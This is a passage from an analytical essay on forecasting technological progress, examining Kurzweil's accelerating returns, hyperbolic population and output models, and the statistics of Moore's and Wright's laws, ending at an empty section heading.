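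Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This figure counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end: ten years at double the 2001 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The difference hardly matters, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress.

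Computing power can be measured, and Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. The doubling time was three years before 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. Moore's law, in the narrow sense of packing more transistors onto a chip, covered only the last part of this trend. The trend began with the mechanical tabulators of the 1890 census and continued through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors before reaching chips. Each technology gave way to the next as it ran out of room for improvement.

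Kurzweil generalized this pattern. A single technology follows an S-curve. As it levels off, engineers switch to a successor that can improve further, and the combined curve is exponential. If a new technology arrives every ten years with a ceiling ten times that of the last, performance rises about tenfold each decade, even though each technology levels off. But if successors arrive at longer and longer intervals, or improve on their predecessors by smaller and smaller factors, the combined curve flattens too. Getting an exponential from S-curves therefore requires the further assumption that somebody will always find the next technology on time, and that it will always be better by at least the same factor.

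Kurzweil had grounds for that assumption in computing, where it had held through four changes of technology. In 2000 he said that there were at least twenty candidates to replace the silicon chip, though one could not tell which would succeed. He was forecasting the rate of progress without specifying the discoveries behind it, so Popper's argument about future knowledge does little to weaken his forecast.

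Kurzweil's two famous dates come from this part of the theory. The critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his repeated prediction that by 2029 AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". It also reports his claim that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, in a Singularity that his law makes inevitable. He gave the arithmetic for 2045 in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and that ten billion brains, his figure for humanity, perform 10²⁶. He expected a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, so a trillion dollars a year would buy a billion times the brainpower of humanity.

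Computing has fallen behind this schedule. A desktop computer of 2001 did a few billion calculations a second, and a graphics card of comparable price today does around a hundred trillion. Speed has therefore grown by a factor of tens of thousands, whereas 25 yearly doublings would have multiplied it by 33 million. Counting the lower-precision arithmetic that AI programs use narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Getting from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁶ calculations a second by 2045 would take forty doublings in nineteen years, or about one every six months. Growth has stayed roughly exponential, but the acceleration of that growth, for which the law is named, has stopped.

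### The milestone chart

Kurzweil used different evidence for the claim that *all* progress accelerates, a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots events from the first life on Earth to the personal computer, including the first complex cells, mammals, stone tools, language, farming, writing, printing and the Industrial Revolution. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it was until the next one. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line.

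Kurzweil called this exponential growth. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, refitted a version of the chart and showed that the curve is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2029. The best fit is close to 2/(2029 − *t*) milestones a year, where *t* is the date. That comes to one per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. Each milestone arrives after about half of the time remaining until 2029 has passed. The fit is almost perfect, and 2029 is also the year that Kurzweil had chosen for human-level AI on other grounds. Korotayev nevertheless thinks 2029 is more likely to be when change starts to slow down.

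I would not put much weight on either reading, and neither should a forecaster.

The gap after any event on the list can't be longer than the time between that event and the present, so the points have to slope the way they do. A forty-year-old could produce a similar chart from a diary: born, left home, married, changed jobs, went on holiday last month, saw the dentist on Tuesday, had coffee this morning. These intervals shrink because people remember recent events in finer detail, so the pattern doesn't mean a singularity is coming.

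Accused of hand-picking his milestones, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists by different people, which showed the same slope. This answers the suspicion that he had rigged the list, but it doesn't solve the diary problem, since all fifteen compilers lived in the present. The version Korotayev refitted came from Modis, who had combined twelve sources with a list of his own, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. Its dates are generally averages of clustered events, as Modis explains, so someone also had to decide which events belonged in each cluster.

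A related complaint, recorded in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, is that Kurzweil chose favorable technologies. The review also gives the sensible answer that this complaint is of little use without specific examples. Airliners are one example, since they cruise at about the speed they reached in the late 1950s. On computing, though, Kurzweil had the better of the argument, because the trend would appear whichever machines were chosen. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he asked whether his critic really imagined that some calculating device of 1901 offered better value than the machines of 2001.

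### Modis and the ceiling

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from much the same milestones. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that every exponential in nature turns out to be the start of an S-curve, which eventually levels off. Kurzweil accepts this but holds that the limit on growth is so far off that the Singularity will come first.

Modis calculated that an exponential runs 15 percent above the matching S-curve when growth has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. He correctly concluded that once a slowdown is that visible, growth has only a factor of seven or eight left. For curves that haven't visibly slowed, he assumed that no growth process has a serious impact on society before it reaches 10 percent of its final size. By that rule, computing could grow at most tenfold after personal computers had filled the world's offices, but it has grown much more than that.

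He also answered the cascade argument by saying that small S-curves fit inside a larger one, which eventually levels off too. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. But the number of stable elements and the size of Italy limited this growth, and nobody knows of a comparable limit on machine intelligence near the human level.

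Fitting an S-curve can produce accurate forecasts. Modis fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and projected that they would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths, when many people feared far worse. The data for the next several years followed his curve. His internet forecasts were less accurate. His American ceiling of 72 percent proved twenty points too low. He also expected the European Union to stop not far above 67 percent and the rest of the world to reach a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years, though he added that a new S-curve might begin after a decade or so of slow growth.

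That qualification lets Modis explain away contrary evidence, as Kurzweil can. Modis can treat a halt in growth as the end of one S-curve and any later growth as the start of another, while Kurzweil can explain any pause as the gap between two technologies. Neither can be proved wrong unless they state beforehand how long a pause may last.

Modis later checked his milestones against events, reporting in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend would have produced new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His S-curve put the next milestone around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology. This resembles an out-of-sample test, but the result depends on who decides what counts as a milestone. An enthusiast could propose the smartphone for 2008, deep learning for 2015 and language models for 2018. If the AI of 2026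 is a milestone, it came about seven years earlier than Modis's S-curve predicted.

### Snooks and the charge of historicism

Graeme Snooks, an economic historian at the Australian National University, raised the philosophical objection in the title of his 2020 chapter, *Is Singularity a Scientific Concept, or the Metaphysical Construct of Historicism?* According to *Fresh Look at the Global History*, Harper's (2020) review of the book containing the chapter, Snooks accused singularity theorists of applying simple models to unsuitable evidence. He maintained that careful empirical work shows that history's true megatrend is exponential rather than hyperbolic.

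Snooks does not deny that history has a megatrend. In *Uncovering the Laws of Global History* (2000), he set out a method for deriving historical laws, which he distinguished from "the old historicist fallacy". *As Big as it Gets* recounts his proposal that each great transformation of life and technology took a third as long as the one before. If the first took *D* years, all the rest together take *D*/3 + *D*/9 + *D*/27 + … = *D*/2 years. Extended without limit, his own rule would produce infinitely many transformations in a finite time, which is a singularity.

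In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, the software engineer Christian Perone makes the charge more carefully. He objects only to the scientific status that futurists claim for Kurzweil's predictions, not to the predictions themselves. His objection seems right about the milestone chart, but it is too harsh on the computing curve, which Kurzweil measured in definite units and which later data could contradict, and partly did.

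### If AI arrives on time

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has held up much better than his critics expected. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* described neuroscientists and AI researchers who objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to achieve this. Kurzweil had bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass as human by 2029. At the end of 2026, AI systems can program, prove theorems and converse fluently enough to pass as people in many settings. They can't yet "do everything that any human being can do", such as nursing a patient or rewiring an old house. With three years left, the weaker version of the forecast, that a machine would pass as human, has more or less come true, and the stronger version is no longer easy to dismiss.

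Kurzweil was less accurate about how AI would be built. He expected researchers to reverse-engineer the human brain, but they instead trained large neural networks on enormous quantities of text, with little help from neuroscience. He still deserves some credit, since he and his peers anticipated the potential of neural networks decades before the hardware could run them, as The New Republic's *The Prophet* points out. His latest book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates. It gives modern neural networks a much larger role and ties the law more closely to information technology, and he now writes of multiplying intelligence millions of times instead of a billion. He is still optimistic. *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds* (Honigmann, 2024) reports that he expects people to live to 150 and expects a technical fix for 3D-printed guns that scanners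 can't detect.

If AI matches people at everything in 2029, that would not necessarily confirm the law of accelerating returns. A more modest claim, C, is that computing would keep getting cheaper and that AI would improve as it did. By Bayes' rule, the arrival of such AI, E, multiplies the odds of the law, L, against C by P(E | L)/P(E | C). If L and C made E equally likely, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. E would still be evidence against the view that human-level AI was centuries away, but it wouldn't help us judge whether stone tools and mammals lie on the same curve as microchips.

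A correct date can be weak evidence for the law used to predict it. Adams's later date, about 2025, fell in the middle of the AI boom and only four years before Kurzweil's, but that doesn't establish that each phase of history lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years.

### The five questions

Kurzweil's claim about computing and his claim about all progress get different answers, so the table separates them.

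| Question | Adams, 1909 | Kurzweil on computing | Kurzweil on all progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or trend? | A supposed law, based on one period | A trend with a partial explanation | A supposed law, based on one history |
| Conditions stated? | No | Some: better tools, growing investment | Hardly any |
| Content or rate? | Content: thinking in terms of the ether | Rate | Both: 2045 requires merging brains with machines |
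| Out-of-sample tests? | Failed in 1921 | Growth continued, but stopped accelerating | None that both sides would accept |
| Choices treated as fixed? | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

The last row matters most for the claim that a takeoff is unstoppable. At a talk Kurzweil gave in 2005, a listener from the Long Now Foundation (2005) was struck that the dot-com boom and bust did not show up on his curve of American e-commerce revenue. That is decent evidence that such trends survive a stock-market crash, but not that they would survive governments set on limiting them, because his curves record what happened while people were eager to pay for faster computers. *Googling the Future* objects that futurism of this kind "radically devalues human choice". Kurzweil's own writing supports this objection. He wrote in 2001 that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the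 illusion of having a hand on the plug.

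## The world population formula of 1960 and hyperbolic growth

Historians can argue forever about what counts as a milestone, but the number of people alive is a definite quantity, even if nobody knows it exactly. In 1960 the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois found that it had followed a hyperbola too. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal Science, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted this formula to them, where N is the population and t the year:

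N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles each time the years remaining until 2026.87 fall by half. (The article gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the years remaining, but its equations imply about 0.50, or 34 years in 1960 instead of 30.) The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87. The article gives the day as Friday, 13 November 2026, which was von Foerster's birthday. The exact date was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, since the article gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way. About 8.3 billion people were alive when the day came.

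For 1960, with 66.87 years to go, the formula gives 1.79 × 10¹¹ / 64.1, or 2.8 billion people, close to the true figure of 3.0 billion. For 2020, with 6.87 years to go, it gives 27 billion, more than three times the true figure. The table also covers the years between and shows the average growth rate over the preceding decade.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth per year, formula | Growth per year, actual |
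|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

For three decades, the formula seemed to hold when people checked it. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 Science article titled *Is Doomsday on Target?* and his own 1987 article, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern dates the failure to about 1993, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). But the growth rates in the table diverged from the formula much earlier. The formula requires growth to speed up every decade, and by the 1970s it was slowing down. The total stayed near the curve for so long only because population had risen above it in the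 1960s and the curve took decades to catch up. A test of hyperbolic growth should therefore check whether growth is still accelerating, because the total can stay close to the curve for a generation after the acceleration has stopped.

### Why the curve fitted, and why it stopped

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and so can form coalitions, and a larger coalition may do better against nature than a small one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population. When they fitted the strength of this effect to the data, they got very nearly dN/dt = aN², whose solution is the simplest hyperbola.

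Economists later gave the coalition a more concrete form. More people have more ideas, because any one of them might think of a better plow. Everybody can use the same idea at once, so better farming spreads and produces more food. If parents respond to more food by raising more children, until living standards are back near subsistence, the population grows and the cycle starts again. Suppose that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population N, and that N rises in proportion to technology. Then the percentage growth rate of N is also proportional to N, which is the formula of 1960.

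This makes the curve an explained trend in Popper's sense, one that holds only if ideas spread and extra output turns into extra people. The second condition failed. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the article came out, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. According to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, the average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in 1950 to a little above two. This decline is part of the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. One leading explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made schooling more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. If so, technological progress began to slow population growth after previously speeding it up.

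The fall has gone further than most forecasters expected. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write that humanity is probably now below replacement fertility, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). They find that none of the usual explanations accounts for the pattern. Population is still growing because the large generations born when birth rates were higher are now having children. The two economists expect population to peak in 2056 (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026), while the United Nations expects the peak in the 2080s.

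Cohen's criticism that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children" is only half fair. The article's subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two millennia, and its last page calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the average family to just over two children by cutting the birth rate in half. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought this would be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on large families. The birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level. China did use coercion, but in most countries birth rates fell mainly because couples wanted fewer children.

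### From people to output

Growth in people has slowed more than growth in what they produce, and economists have fitted similar curves to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The usual equation is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is output and a and b are constants. If b is zero, growth is exponential, and if b is above zero, it is hyperbolic. If a hyperbolic economy is growing at a rate g today, the formula becomes infinite in 1/(bg) years. At 4 percent growth, that is 25 years away if b is 1 and 50 years away if b is 0.5.

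Estimates of b vary. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer estimated it at 1.22, using population figures that reach back a million years and stop in 1960. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that world production from AD 1 to 1973 almost perfectly fits a curve that rises as the inverse square of the time remaining, which corresponds to a b of 0.5.

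The most careful attempt is by David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a funder with an interest in the risks of AI. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he studied gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. A smooth curve can't represent plagues and wars, so he added random shocks whose effects carry forward. In one simulated history output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. Roodman hoped the randomness would make infinite output possible instead of certain, but it barely lowered the probability. His best estimate of b was 0.55. The median year of explosion was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the probability that output would never explode was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he writes that the fit makes an explosion "all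 but inevitable".

That tiny probability assumes the equation is right, as Roodman acknowledges in a footnote. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance the equation is wrong can get at most about 90 percent confidence from it.

Roodman also tested the equation against history by refitting it to the data before each date and comparing the next figure with many simulated continuations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile each time. If the model were right, the chance of this happening at any three given dates would be one in a thousand. The four figures since 1990 were all low. As a rough calculation from his estimates, if b is 0.55 and output reaches infinity in 2047, the economy should have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. It had doubled since 2000, which takes only about 3.7 percent a year. Total output in 2019 was still close to the curve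 although growth had fallen below it, much as with world population around 1990.

Roodman does not take the infinity literally. Real innovations take time to spread, which is enough to prevent it, and when he added natural resources to a related model, the explosion used them up and turned into a collapse. He reads the result as a sign that growth is unstable and could spike or plunge. He also argues, reasonably, that steady growth is the special case that needs explaining, though some economists find it more natural. Robert Solow's standard textbook model produces steady growth because it assumes that technology improves at a constant rate, however rich the economy is. Solow himself joked about models in which output "will exceed any stated bound before Christmas". But a model that lets societies invest in technology and people as well as in factories usually explodes or decays. American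 income per person has nevertheless grown at an average of about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no clear acceleration, and nobody has an equally simple theory of why.

### One curve or several revolutions

The evidence for a single hyperbola depends heavily on the distant past, where the data are poor. Population figures for the years before about 1800 are partly guesses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, two historians whose estimates many researchers use, acknowledged this when they wrote, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Most output figures for the same period are little more than population figures converted into dollars. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE, for example, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, the estimated cost of bare subsistence.

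Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought this was too weak a basis for a law. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he questioned whether the ancient data can show that growth accelerated continuously. He considered a rival account in which growth was roughly exponential for long periods and jumped to a higher rate a few times, most notably with farming and industry. Two or three exponentials joined end to end can look much like a hyperbola if the early data points are few and uncertain. Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, but that any b above zero is enough for a singularity. That is mathematically correct, but it doesn't answer the rival account, because a curve fitted through a few jumps will also give a b above zero.

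Later work on population gives Garfinkel some support. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the data up to 2023 and found several growth regimes. Until about 3000 BCE population grew exponentially, roughly tripling every three thousand years. It then accelerated gently until around 1700, when the speed of growth quadrupled. Population joined the hyperbola that reaches infinity near 2030 only at that point, and it left that curve after 2000. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His replacement curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030, which already looks wrong, since the world has about that many people now and adds some 70 million a year.

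In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson based a forecast on past jumps in the growth rate. He described two million years of output as a sequence of exponential growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before, and each multiplied output by a few hundred before the next took over. He suggested that if the pattern continued, a new mode might appear within a century, with the economy doubling in days. But three modes provide only two transitions, so the factor of a hundred is an average of two numbers. Roodman notes that an endless series of such jumps would also lead to a singularity.

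The two accounts imply different ways to forecast the next acceleration. If growth follows a true hyperbola, it speeds up because the economy is getting larger, so a forecaster can read the date off the curve. If history consists of jumps, each jump needed something new, such as crops or coal, and the forecaster has to say what the next new thing will be and why it will arrive. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to continuous acceleration. That seems about right, and an ambiguous fit can't show that an AI takeoff is inevitable.

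### Multiplying machines instead of people

The best defense of explosive growth accepts that the old trend has ended. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that growth accelerated for ten thousand years because labor, capital and technology could all increase as output rose, and that the demographic transition then broke the link between output and labor. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) also argues that slowing population growth cancelled the singularity. Both suggest that AI might restart the acceleration. A richer society can build more computers even though it does not have more children, and if AI can do people's work, including research, greater wealth can again increase labor and improve technology.

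A toy example of Roodman's shows why the link matters. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology too doubles it again, to 4. If the economy then adds those 4 units to each input, every input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises to 36. One more round takes the inputs to 42 and output to 1,764. Output has grown by factors of 4, 9 and 49. If labor didn't grow, each round would add much less.

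Now let machines stand in for labor. Write X for the number of machine workers and A for what each produces, so that output is AX. If owners reinvest a fraction s of output in building more machines, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, then

dX/dt = (sA − d)X

If A is constant, this is ordinary exponential growth, though possibly very fast. Human labor can't grow like this, because the birth rate doesn't depend on how much the economy reinvests. If more machines do more research and so raise A, the growth rate rises too. If A rises as X to the power b, and few machines wear out, the equation again gives hyperbolic growth, with machines in place of people.

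This argument is sound, but the conclusion depends on how much of the work machines can do. Suppose that a tenth of the work that goes into every product still requires people. Even if machines did the rest instantly and for free, output per person could rise at most tenfold. That would be an enormous change, comparable to the rise in average world income since 1820, but it would be a one-time increase rather than an endless acceleration. New ideas may also become harder to find, though Roodman shows that acceleration can continue provided that investment in research grows fast enough. Davidson concludes that explosive growth, which he defines as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, is plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

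### What kind of claim remains

Judged by the five questions, the defense makes a different kind of claim from the curves it defends. The formula of 1960 and Roodman's equation describe trends, and both reach infinity at a finite date because they assume that a past relation between size and growth continues. The AI version has the form of a law: *whenever* machines can do nearly all the work that people do, their owners reinvest enough of the output, and materials and energy hold out, growth will accelerate. Economists can dispute this law, but Garfinkel's doubts about ancient population figures hardly affect it, because history serves only as an example of the same feedback with people.

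This defense of the hyperbolic trend gives up its predicted date. Roodman's 2047 is based on thousands of years in which the additional workers were human. If acceleration is to resume when machines can replace them, its timing depends on when AI reaches that point, which historical data on output and population can't tell us. Popper's argument about future knowledge has little force against the old curves, because forecasters can extend a growth rate without knowing which discoveries people will make. It has more force against the AI version, because that version's first condition may require inventions that nobody has made yet.

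In out-of-sample tests, the 1960 formula matched population totals for about thirty years and then missed by a wide margin, while Roodman's equation underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and has overestimated it since 1990. The AI version has not been tested, because its conditions have never held.

The arguments also differ in how they treat human choice. Von Foerster and colleagues projected past birth rates forward to persuade people to change them. Roodman says his model leaves out, among other things, how people respond to changing circumstances. In the AI version, somebody has to decide to build the machines and keep reinvesting the proceeds in more of them, so the reinvestment rate, s, is partly a matter of choice. If the owners reinvest too little to replace the machines that wear out, sA is smaller than d and the number of machines shrinks.

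## Moore's law and the statistics of progress curves

Von Foerster and his students fitted a single long series, world population. Manufactured products supply dozens of shorter series, so a statistician can test a forecasting rule on technologies that weren't used to devise it. The most famous series is for computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote that the number of transistors a manufacturer could economically put on one chip had doubled in each of the previous four years. He projected that if this continued, the number would grow from about 64 to 65,000 by 1975, or ten more doublings, as the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* recounts. In 1975 Moore, by then head of Intel, reported that the industry had met his projection, and he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

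The revision from doubling every year to doubling every two years cut the predicted growth over a decade from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32. People have called both rates Moore's law, along with a doubling every 18 months. Mollick (2006) thought the law's reputation for unshakeable accuracy did not fit well with its actual performance. Still, chips improved at a fairly steady rate for decades, and so did many less glamorous products.

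### Costs that fall with time, and costs that fall with production

Statisticians use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls at a constant percentage rate:

p = p₀e^(−at)

Here p is the cost of one unit after inflation, t is time in years and a is the rate of improvement. An older rule comes from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of airplanes in 1936. Wright's law makes cost depend on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever produced:

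p = Bx^(−w)

B and w are constants, and each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.43, the cost falls by 26 percent with every doubling. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing, so the more airplanes they have built, the cheaper the next one is.

The two rules differ on whether people can change the pace of progress. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) points out that Moore's law makes progress inexorable, because time is the only variable in its formula. Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls faster when people make more of it and stops falling when they stop making it.

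Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart in practice. Sahal showed in 1979 that if cumulative production grows exponentially, as e^(gt), then Wright's law turns into Moore's law with a = wg. Around 2010, for example, production of solar panels was doubling every three years, so g was 0.23. With w at 0.43, Wright's law predicts that the cost would fall by about 10 percent a year, which is how fast it had been falling. The two laws diverge only when the growth rate of production changes. If production had started doubling every two years, Wright's law would have predicted a fall of 14 percent a year, while Moore's law would still have predicted 10 percent.

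### A contest between rules

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, memory chips, solar panels and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They then used hindcasting to test six rules for predicting costs. For each technology, they chose a past year, fitted each rule only to the data up to that year, and compared its predictions with the actual costs in all later years. They then moved the starting year forward and repeated the test.

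Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Wright's law had an advantage, though, because it predicts cost from cumulative production, and the test supplied the true production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. A rule that combined the two laws fitted the past well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. It had more constants to adjust, so it fitted random variation in each record along with the trend, which is why forecasting rules need to be tested on data that wasn't used to fit them.

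Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Beer, sodium and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when Moore's law badly over- or underestimates a cost, Wright's law usually makes a similar error in the same direction. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the records, so we can't tell from them whether costs fall because time passes or because people keep making things.

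### How far a forecast can miss

A single predicted number is of little use without some idea of how wrong it may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for Moore's law. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In a random walk with drift, the log cost changes each year by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. (This K is not the ceiling of a logistic curve.) The effect of a bad year is permanent, whereas a cost that followed a fixed trend line would return to the line. The forecast therefore starts from the latest cost, and shocks accumulate from there.

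Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and predicts the cost h years ahead. The error has two sources. The h shocks still to come each have variance K², which adds up to hK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it is an average of m noisy changes and so has variance K²/m. Extending it for h years multiplies that error by h and its variance by h², which gives h²K²/m. Adding the two and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the error:

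K√(h + h²/m)

Farmer and Lafond estimate K = 0.15 for solar modules. With 20 years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, the formula gives an error of 0.15 × √40, or about 0.95, in the logarithm of the cost. That is a factor of e^0.95, or about 2.6, in the cost itself. Solar modules had been getting cheaper by about 10 percent a year, so the central forecast is that the cost falls by a factor of 7.4. If the model is right, the chance is about two in three that the cost ends up between 5 and 35 percent of where it started.

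Farmer and Lafond checked the formula by hindcasting 53 technologies. They used only five yearly changes for each forecast so that they could make more forecasts, 6,391 in all, of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, probably because shocks carry over from one year to the next. They got a good match by assuming that 63 percent of each year's shock recurs in the following year.

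The table applies both versions to the solar example. The last two columns give one standard deviation of the forecast error, expressed as a factor above or below the forecast cost.

| Years ahead | Predicted fall in cost | Error if shocks are independent | Error if shocks carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1-fold | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6-fold | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 7.4-fold | 2.6 | 3.6 |
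| 40 | 55-fold | 5.2 | 9.3 |

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module prices. Modules cost 82 cents a watt in 2013, and their method gave a probability of about 5 percent that the price would be at least that high in 2030. Its central forecast for 2025 works out at 25 cents in 2013 dollars. Chinese factories were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt in 2025, or roughly 7 cents in 2013 dollars. The forecast was more than three times the actual price, a miss of about one and a half of its own standard deviations. This is a large error, but errors that large should happen occasionally under their method.

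### Forecasting progress without foreseeing inventions

None of these forecasts needed information about inventions. Solar panels became cheaper after 2013 partly because manufacturers began slicing silicon with diamond-coated wire and adopted new cell designs, but Farmer and Lafond did not have to anticipate either change because they used only past prices. Anyone who argues that nobody can forecast technology because knowledge grows unpredictably has to explain why this method worked for thousands of forecasts. Popper's argument still applies to what will be invented, but the rate at which inventions reduce a cost is often predictable, and so, within limits, is the size of the forecast error.

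This is a good empirical case for predictable technology, and the best one. It gives less support to treating microchips as a template for all technology, which Fisher and Severini note Kurzweil did. Nagy and colleagues quote the opposite view from Bill Gates, who considered exponential improvement rare and said that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model".

Gates was right about the speed of the curve, though not about its shape. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, only five had costs that fell by more than 12 percent a year: transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Costs fell by between 2 and 10 percent a year for most of the chemicals, and by 2 percent for American milk. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, with yearly shocks that grew almost in proportion to the rate of improvement.

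### Which technologies have curves

Both teams used whatever data they could find. A technology gets a long cost record if companies keep making it and someone keeps recording its price, and usually neither happens for products that fail early. Nagy and colleagues mention that annual production rarely fell much in their database. Other collections have the same problem. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* sought long series from reputable sources for as many technologies as possible.

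More importantly, Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 of their original 66 technologies, including crude oil, corn and nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They judged this from each complete record, which included the years they would then "forecast". Someone forecasting in 1970 could not have known to leave out nuclear power, whose cost later rose steeply. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their test on random halves of the remaining technologies, but they had already removed the failures. Their error formula therefore suits technologies that turned out to improve. A new technology might not improve, and K doesn't include that risk. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were also too low, by a factor of about three.

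A more basic limit is that a cost curve only tracks how cheaply people can make something that already exists. Forecasters can use it to date a future event if the event is defined by cost. For example, Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar modules that cost three times as much as a rival with a flat price would probably undercut it after about eleven years. But although the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 today, that curve can't be used to predict when doctors will be able to cure a given inherited disease.

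To predict a new ability from the falling price of computing, a forecaster also needs to know how the amount of computing relates to what it can do. Kurzweil supplied such a relation by estimating the computing power of the brain. AI scaling laws cover part of it with measurements, relating computing power to how well a model predicts text. Without such a relation, the chip curve is consistent both with superintelligence arriving through better software on existing hardware and with it still not arriving after another thirty years of cheaper chips.

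### Why the chip curve lasted

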